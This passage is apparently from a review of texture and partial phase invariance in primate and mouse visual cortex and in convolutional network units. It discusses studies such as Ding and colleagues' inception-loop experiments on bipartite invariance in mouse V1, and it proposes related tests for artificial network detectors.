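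The preference also appears in V4 and in mice. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* describes it in many V2 and V4 recordings but not in V1. *Efficient coding of natural images in the mouse visual cortex* (Bolaños, Orlandi and colleagues, 2024) compared V1 with LM, the mouse counterpart of V2, using textures synthesised from VGG-16 activity and matched scrambled images. Textures and scrambled images were easier to tell apart from activity in LM, with a discriminability (d′) of 0.79 compared with 0.41 in V1. But V1 also responded slightly more to textures than to scrambled images, so mouse V1 may be more sensitive to higher-order structure than macaque V1.

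### Combining the two tests

A high shift-invariance index shows that a unit responds to one texture at nearly every offset, but not whether the right frequencies alone would be enough to produce that response. A positive modulation index shows that a unit responds more strongly to textures than to noise with the same power, but only on average. A unit can therefore score well on either index even if it responds strongly to some images of a texture and not at all to others.

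Ziemba and colleagues separately measured tolerance to different samples of a texture. For each neuron, they divided the variance of its responses across families by the variance across samples of the same family. The typical ratio was 0.40 in V1 and 0.63 in V2, so V2 neurons were both more selective for families and more tolerant of changes within them. Neurons more sensitive to the phase of a grating tended to have lower ratios, with a correlation of −0.47 in V1 and −0.22 in V2. Tolerance to new samples is therefore related to phase invariance but is not the same property, since a new sample also rearranges the features.

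Laskar and colleagues found ratios of 0.18 in AlexNet's first layer and 0.29 in its second. The responses of a typical second-layer unit therefore varied more than three times as much between samples of one texture as between textures. Most of these units respond more strongly to texture than to noise, but this doesn't show that they are texture units in the sense that Cadena and colleagues use.

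No known study has measured both properties in the texture units of VGG-19. A researcher could scramble the phases of a unit's canvas, cut windowed crops from the result, and compare the unit's responses to these crops with its responses to the original crops.

| Response to the original crops | Response to the scrambled crops | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High at every offset | High at every offset | The unit tolerates shifts but needs only the right frequencies |
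| High at every offset | Low | The unit tolerates shifts and is selective for higher-order structure |
| High at a few offsets | Low | The unit needs a particular structure in a particular place |
| High at a few offsets | High at a few offsets | The unit responds to one phase of a wave, like a simple cell |

Only the combination in the second row shows both tolerance to shifts and selectivity for higher-order structure. The experiment would need several scrambled versions of each canvas, because a single one could happen to activate the unit strongly. Every crop should also have the same contrast, since scrambling can spread contrast from the middle of the canvas to its edges. The grid unit's pattern may survive scrambling, so showing the vertical and horizontal lines separately would better test whether the unit needs both.

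## Texture crops tested on neurons in visual cortex

Cadena and colleagues also ran their template search on a model of monkey V1, a three-layer convolutional network that predicts how individual neurons respond to natural images. The templates showed the two known cell types, phase-sensitive simple cells and phase-invariant complex cells. The researchers saw no other invariances and concluded that V1 cells probably have no other major ones.

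That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The search can reveal only invariances that the predictive network has learned, and the researchers judged the templates by eye. They don't report a texture test on these neurons.

Ding and colleagues, including Cadena, later found another kind of invariance in mouse V1, which they call bipartite invariance. Many neurons there tolerate shifts of a texture in one part of the receptive field but need a fixed pattern in the rest. An earlier conference abstract, *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, 2022), had described this as invariance to phase shifts within a localised region.

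The monkey and mouse results may differ because of differences between the species. In *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues contrast the complex images that most excite mouse neurons with the Gabor-like receptive fields of primates. But the difference in results could also come from the methods, and running the mouse experiments on monkeys would settle the question.

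### Predicting responses and checking them

Ding and colleagues used a procedure called an inception loop, which returns to the same neurons on different days:

1. Show an awake mouse 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each. Record thousands of V1 neurons with a microscope that tracks calcium, which rises when a neuron fires.
2. Train the predictive networks overnight, giving them the mouse's pupil and running speed as well as the photographs.
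3. Use this model to synthesise images for each neuron.
4. Show the images to the same mouse, find the same neurons again, and compare their responses with the predictions.

The researchers tested the model on 100 photographs kept out of training. They divided the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by the highest correlation that the neurons' noise allows. The median was 0.71 over 33,714 neurons from 14 mice. Squaring this gives about 0.5, so the model accounts for only about half of the explainable variance in a typical neuron, which makes the check in step 4 essential. On average, 56% of the neurons chosen for synthesis passed the tests confirming that the same cell had been found again.

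### How strongly the varied images drive neurons

The model predicted that each of a neuron's 20 varied exciting inputs (VEIs) would produce at least 85% of the response to its most exciting input (MEI). In recordings from 500 neurons in eight mice, the VEIs produced 75% of the MEI response on average. The shortfall is small but statistically clear across the population. Only 1.2% of individual neurons differed significantly from 85% after correction for multiple tests, but 20 presentations of each kind of image are too few to detect moderate differences in a noisy neuron.

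An average over 20 images could also hide a few that produce weak responses. The researchers therefore tested ten VEIs on each of 149 neurons, showing every image 20 times. Of these 1,490 images, 18.4% produced a response significantly below 85% of the MEI response, or 3.0% after correction. The researchers used the uncorrected rate to estimate that a single VEI typically produces 64% to 73% of the MEI response. Real neurons thus tolerate the variations somewhat less well than the model does.

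Ding and colleagues also tested whether the VEIs work simply because they resemble the MEI. Their control images were closer to the MEI, pixel by pixel, than any of the VEIs. Randomly altered copies of the MEI drove the neurons 55% as strongly as the VEIs did, and photograph patches similar to the MEI drove them 63% as strongly. The neurons therefore tolerate particular changes to the MEI much better than others of the same size or smaller.

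The V1 population in mice distinguishes VEIs to which the target neuron responds about equally. The researchers trained a classifier on the population's activity to identify which of two VEIs a mouse was seeing. Its median accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is evidence against the possibility that mice see too coarsely to tell the VEIs apart.

### Whole textures and partial textures

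For some neurons, the VEIs looked like crops from one texture. Ding and colleagues call these neurons texture cells, by analogy with the units in artificial networks. For many other neurons, one part of the image varied between VEIs while the rest stayed much the same.

The researchers compared two ways of describing such sets of images. The whole-texture model is the crop test from VGG-19, with the neuron's MEI mask as the window. The partial-texture model builds each image from two pieces:

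VEI = m_V T + m_F MEI

Here T is a random crop from a synthesised texture, and the mask m_V shows the crop only in the variable part of the receptive field. The mask m_F shows the MEI in the rest of the receptive field. A new crop changes only the first term. If m_V covers the whole receptive field, the second term disappears and the equation describes the whole-texture model.

The search optimises the texture with the fixed part already in place, so the texture only has to drive the neuron in combination with that part.

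In the recordings, texture crops that filled the whole receptive field produced 31% of the response that the VEIs did, and partial textures produced 86%. After correction for multiple tests, 29.4% of neurons responded significantly differently to the whole textures than to the VEIs, and no neurons responded significantly differently to the partial textures than to the VEIs.

The 31% is the nearest biological counterpart of the shift-invariance index. It is close to 0.32, the score of a single rectified filter, so the average neuron in these experiments would score no higher than a simple cell on the whole-texture test. Because the 31% is an average, some texture cells may still respond strongly to every crop.

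However, the contrast between 31% and 86% overstates the case for the partial-texture model. Partial textures have an advantage because they copy part of the MEI, and they vary less because that part never changes. If the variable part were tiny, the image would produce nearly the full MEI response in any neuron. Ding and colleagues therefore excluded neurons whose partial-texture images consisted mostly of the fixed part, and the remaining neurons still responded strongly.

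### Choosing the variable part

Differences between a neuron's VEIs indicate where it tolerates change. Ding and colleagues calculated how much each pixel varied across the 20 VEIs for each neuron. They then made a series of masks, starting with the most variable pixels and adding more in steps, so that the masks contained between 20% and 60% of the total variance. They optimised a separate texture for each mask.

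A larger variable part allows more varied images but usually lowers the predicted response. To balance the two, the researchers chose the mask with the highest harmonic mean

H = 2rd/(r + d)

where r is the average predicted response and d is the average pixel distance between the images. Both are shares of the highest value that any of the neuron's masks achieved. The harmonic mean penalises imbalance:

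| Variable part | r | d | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Large | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.57 |

In this invented example, the medium mask wins although it is best on neither measure.

This procedure assigns a variable part to every neuron. Even a simple cell's VEIs differ slightly, because the search adds noise at the start and the model is imperfect, so some pixels always vary more than others. A successful division into two parts is therefore weak evidence of bipartite invariance until researchers run the same procedure on cells that lack it.

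### The bipartite invariance index

For this comparison, Ding and colleagues measured how much of a neuron's response remains as the texture covers more of the receptive field. They plotted the average predicted response against the size of the variable part, from 0 to 1, and fitted a smooth curve. The area under the curve is the bipartite invariance index.

| Cells | Median index |
|---|---|
| Simulated simple cells | 0.53 |
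| Mouse V1 neurons | 0.65 |
| Simulated complex cells | 0.87 |

The simulated cells are good baselines because noise and modelling errors affect them as well as the real neurons. The researchers generated noisy responses to 5,000 photographs for 60 simple and 60 complex cells. They then trained the same kind of network on those responses and searched for images in the same way as for the real neurons.

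The median V1 neuron lies about a third of the way from simple to complex cells. This shows partial tolerance, but the index doesn't measure how sharply the receptive field divides. Suppose one neuron responds fully until the texture covers half its receptive field, then drops to 30%, while another declines steadily from 100% to 30% as the texture spreads. The area under the response curve is 0.65 for both, although only the first neuron's receptive field has two distinct parts. Other tests are needed to show the division.

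### Removing and replacing each part

Ding and colleagues hid one part of the MEI at a time to test whether a neuron needs both parts. In other images, they replaced one part of the partial-texture stimulus with different content. The table gives the recorded response as a share of the response to the unaltered image.

| Change | Remaining response |
|---|---|
| Hide the fixed part | 74% |
| Hide the variable part | 33% |
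| Replace the fixed part with random patches of photographs | 55% |
| Replace the texture with one made for another neuron | 74% |

Each change reduced the response, so both parts contribute to it. The masks did not fully cover the part they were meant to hide, which the researchers say probably made each part look less important than it is.

The variable part contributes most to the response, but its content seems to matter less than the fixed part's. Neurons kept 74% of their response when the texture was replaced with another neuron's, but only 33% when it was hidden. These percentages are relative to different reference images, but they suggest that much of the response depends on having some texture there rather than exactly the right one. A neuron that responds to a wide range of textures will also respond to shifted copies of one texture, so some of the shift tolerance may reflect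 weak selectivity.

In the fixed part, by contrast, random content reduced the response more than hiding that part did, as one would expect if the wrong pattern suppresses the neuron. But the random patches came from photographs, while the replacement textures came from searches for images that drive V1 neurons. The comparison would be fairer if both came from the same source.

### Other explanations for the divided receptive field

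A receptive field could look divided without being so. Ding and colleagues tried two alternative ways of building the images. One gives both parts a texture of their own:

VEI = m_V T₁ + (m_MEI − m_V) T₂

where m_MEI is the mask for the whole receptive field. These images drove neurons less well and looked less like the original VEIs, so shifting the content of the fixed part does reduce the response.

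The other alternative mixes a shifting texture with the MEI over the whole receptive field:

VEI = (1 − c) m_MEI T + c MEI

With c = 1 the image is always the MEI, as for an ideal simple cell, and with c = 0 it is a whole-field texture, as for an ideal complex cell. Intermediate values describe a neuron that is partly simple and partly complex everywhere. For each neuron, the researchers chose the c that best balanced response and diversity. These images were again less effective than partial textures and resembled the VEIs less. This is the best evidence that tolerance is concentrated in one region. A steady gradient of tolerance across the receptive field remains possible, since neither alternative describes one.

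Recording errors could also imitate the effect. If the microscope mixed the signals of two neighbouring neurons, a simple cell and a complex cell, the mixture would look like a single neuron with one fixed and one tolerant part. The researchers therefore recorded 364 neurons in the same layers with electrodes, which detect electrical spikes directly. The diversity and bipartite indices of these neurons were similar to those measured with the microscope. The indices also did not depend on how often two spikes were too close together to come from one neuron, which is a standard sign of mixed signals.

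Eye movements could also make a model neuron look more tolerant than the real one, because they shift the image on the retina. The model corrects for pupil position, and training it separately on trials with small or large eye movements gave stable results. The two parts did not match the centre and surround of the classical receptive field. When the researchers mapped that field with small dots, they found no consistent relation between its position and either part.

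### Which neurons the percentages describe

In nine of the 14 mice used for recordings with synthetic images, Ding and colleagues selected neurons for their varied VEIs rather than at random. They considered only neurons whose VEIs were more varied than the size of their MEI would predict, and drew from the top half of that group. If about half of all neurons exceed the prediction, the selected neurons came from roughly the top quarter by this measure.

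This is a sensible way to study invariance but a poor way to estimate how common invariance is. In the other five mice, the researchers chose neurons at random from all those that responded reliably and that the model predicted well. This pool included about 79% of the neurons in all but one of the 14 mice. The findings also held for the randomly chosen neurons. The bipartite indices and the frequency results below come from 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, so they are more representative than the responses of 31% and 86%.

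### A search through 41 million crops

Tolerances found with synthetic images might never matter in natural vision. Ding and colleagues therefore took 41 million crops from ImageNet photographs, masked them, matched their mean and contrast to those of the MEI, and ran them through the model. Only 0.006% reached 85% of the predicted MEI response, the level required of a VEI. If that is an average over neurons, it amounts to about 2,500 crops per neuron. But only 37% of neurons had more than 20 such crops, so those neurons must account for nearly all of them.

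The share of effective crops depends strongly on the threshold. At 64% of the MEI response, the lower end of what single VEIs achieved in recordings, the share rises but is still only 0.17%, or about 70,000 of 41 million crops.

The crops that reached 85% closely resembled the neuron's VEIs, which suggests that the synthetic images contain features that occur in photographs. The crops were less varied than the VEIs, so some of the variations that a neuron tolerates may be uncommon in nature, or the search may have needed more photographs to find them. The researchers favour sparseness as the explanation, meaning that each neuron responds strongly to very few natural images.

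For most neurons, the search did not find the full set of 20 crops needed for comparison with the VEIs. It also did not test the same natural texture at different positions in a neuron's receptive field. Different photographs that activate a neuron equally well are evidence of invariance, but they do not separate the effect of shifts from that of other changes.

### Do less invariant neurons feed more invariant ones?

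In Hubel and Wiesel's pooling model, complex cells receive input from simple cells. Ding and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings of more than 75,000 neurons in one mouse with a map of their connections from electron microscopy. They measured invariance with the diversity index, which runs from 0 for an ideal simple cell to 1 for an ideal complex cell.

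The mouse had watched videos rather than the 5,100 photographs. The researchers used a model trained on the videos to predict responses to the photographs, then trained a second network on those predictions and used that network for synthesis. In three other mice, VEIs made this way reached 80% of the MEI response. The diversity indices from this method correlated at only 0.46 with those from direct recordings, so they are rather noisy.

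The analysis covered 19 sending neurons and their 706 connections to other neurons in the same layers. On average, the receiving neuron's diversity index was 0.16 higher than the sending neuron's. For pairs whose branches passed within 5 micrometres of each other without forming a synapse, the difference was 0.14. Most of the increase therefore does not depend on a synaptic connection, and the remaining 0.02 is barely significant (P = 0.04). Sending neurons with lower indices formed more synapses for a given length of shared path, with a rank correlation of −0.49.

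Both results are in the direction that Hubel and Wiesel's model predicts, but the evidence is weak. The diversity index also includes variation of any kind among VEIs, so the analysis doesn't show whether the inputs to a bipartite neuron's texture part supply the different phases that pooling would require.

### Partial invariance in network units

Given the mouse results, a low shift-invariance index in VGG-19 or ResNet-50 may not mean that a unit lacks invariance across its whole receptive field. Taking different crops from a canvas shifts the content of the whole field at once, so if any part of it needs a fixed pattern, most crops will fail to activate the unit, however tolerant the other parts are.

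A model unit with two halves shows the problem. Each half outputs at most 1 for its preferred stripes. The unit adds the two outputs, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero, so it responds fully only when both halves do. A phase-invariant half outputs 1 at every phase of its preferred stripes, while a phase-sensitive half's output is a rectified cosine of the phase. The table shows average responses over all phases, as shares of the peak, when both halves prefer the same stripes.

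| Model unit | Stripes shift everywhere | Only the right half shifts | Only the left half shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves phase-invariant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the right half phase-invariant | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Neither half phase-invariant | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

When the whole field shifts, the half-invariant unit scores almost as low as the unit with no invariance. Shifting only the right half separates the two units completely. The half-invariant unit would score 0.66 on the whole-field test if it added its halves without the subtraction, so its score also depends on how it combines its halves.

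The circle unit in VGG-19's conv3_1 could be phase invariant in only part of its receptive field. It needs a contour in the lower half, but it might tolerate shifts of a texture in the upper half. Cadena and colleagues showed that hardly any units in ResNet-50 are phase invariant across the whole receptive field, which leaves open whether many are invariant in part of it.

A unit can also pass a partial test because the texture lies where pixels have little or no influence on its response, such as near the edge of the receptive field. The texture could then move freely without affecting the response. Hiding the texture and replacing it with other textures, as in the mouse experiments, would reveal these cases. If the response doesn't fall, the unit was not detecting the texture.

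The test would be easier to run on a network than on a mouse, because a network's responses have no noise, its derivatives are exact, and a researcher could test every channel. The six templates that Cadena and colleagues made for each unit may be too few for a reliable map of pixel variance, but making more would only take more computation.

### High-low-frequency detectors

Ding and colleagues also found that, in about 77% of the 1,200 random mouse neurons, the variable part of the receptive field was tuned to finer detail (higher spatial frequencies) than the fixed part. Simulated simple and complex cells showed only marginal differences.

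This could help a mouse find the edges of objects. The researchers ran over a million crops from photographs of birds through the model. For 51% of neurons, the line between bird and background matched the division of the receptive field significantly better in the most effective crops than in random ones, while for 5% it matched worse.

They then replaced bird and background with gratings, and 99.1% of the model neurons responded most to an image with a boundary between two different gratings. Three of the four image types contained such boundaries, so a random choice would give 75%. Only 17% of simulated simple cells and 25% of simulated complex cells preferred an image with a boundary. Among the model neurons, 39% responded most to a boundary where only the frequency differed, and 22% to one where only the orientation differed. All these figures are model predictions, which the researchers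 did not check by showing the bird or grating images to mice.

The researchers compare these neurons to a family of units in artificial networks. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, found 15 units in one layer of InceptionV1 that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. Photographs that activate them often show a sharply focused object, such as a hummingbird's head feathers, against a blurred background. The units also respond to changes between fine and coarse patterns within an object, so they do more than detect object boundaries.

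Schubert and colleagues traced the weights that produce this response. The units in the layers below fall into two groups, one responding to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones. A detector's weights from the fine-pattern group are positive on one side of its receptive field and negative on the other, and its weights from the coarse-pattern group are the reverse. Different arrangements of the same two groups produce detectors for different orientations. AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50 have similar detectors, all about 30% of the way through the network.

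The whole-field test would be misleading for these units. Suppose a detector responds in proportion to how much more fine texture it sees on the right than on the left, regardless of the textures' phase. A canvas with coarse texture on its left half and fine texture on its right half drives the detector fully only when the boundary runs through the middle of the crop. As the crop moves sideways, the response falls steadily to zero, so the average is about half the peak. The detector would seem to have mediocre phase invariance, even though shifting either texture within its own side does not change the response.

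No published study appears to have run the partial-texture test on these detectors. Schubert and colleagues varied the orientation of the boundary and the ratio of the two frequencies, but did not shift one side's texture while holding the other side still. They also made varied images that all activate one detector, and all of them kept the contrast between fine and coarse. This suggests that the detector tolerates some changes within each side, but it does not separate the effect of shifts from that of other changes.

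A researcher could shift the fine side while holding the coarse side fixed, do the reverse, and then shift both independently. If the detectors resemble mouse neurons, only shifting the coarse side should reduce the response much. Judging by the weights, the result may be different. When Schubert and colleagues tested the combined fine-pattern and coarse-pattern inputs, both responded to frequency largely regardless of orientation. If both are also insensitive to phase, the detectors should tolerate shifts on either side. They would then fit the model with two variable textures that Ding and colleagues rejected for mouse V1, and would resemble mouse neurons only in their preferred frequencies.
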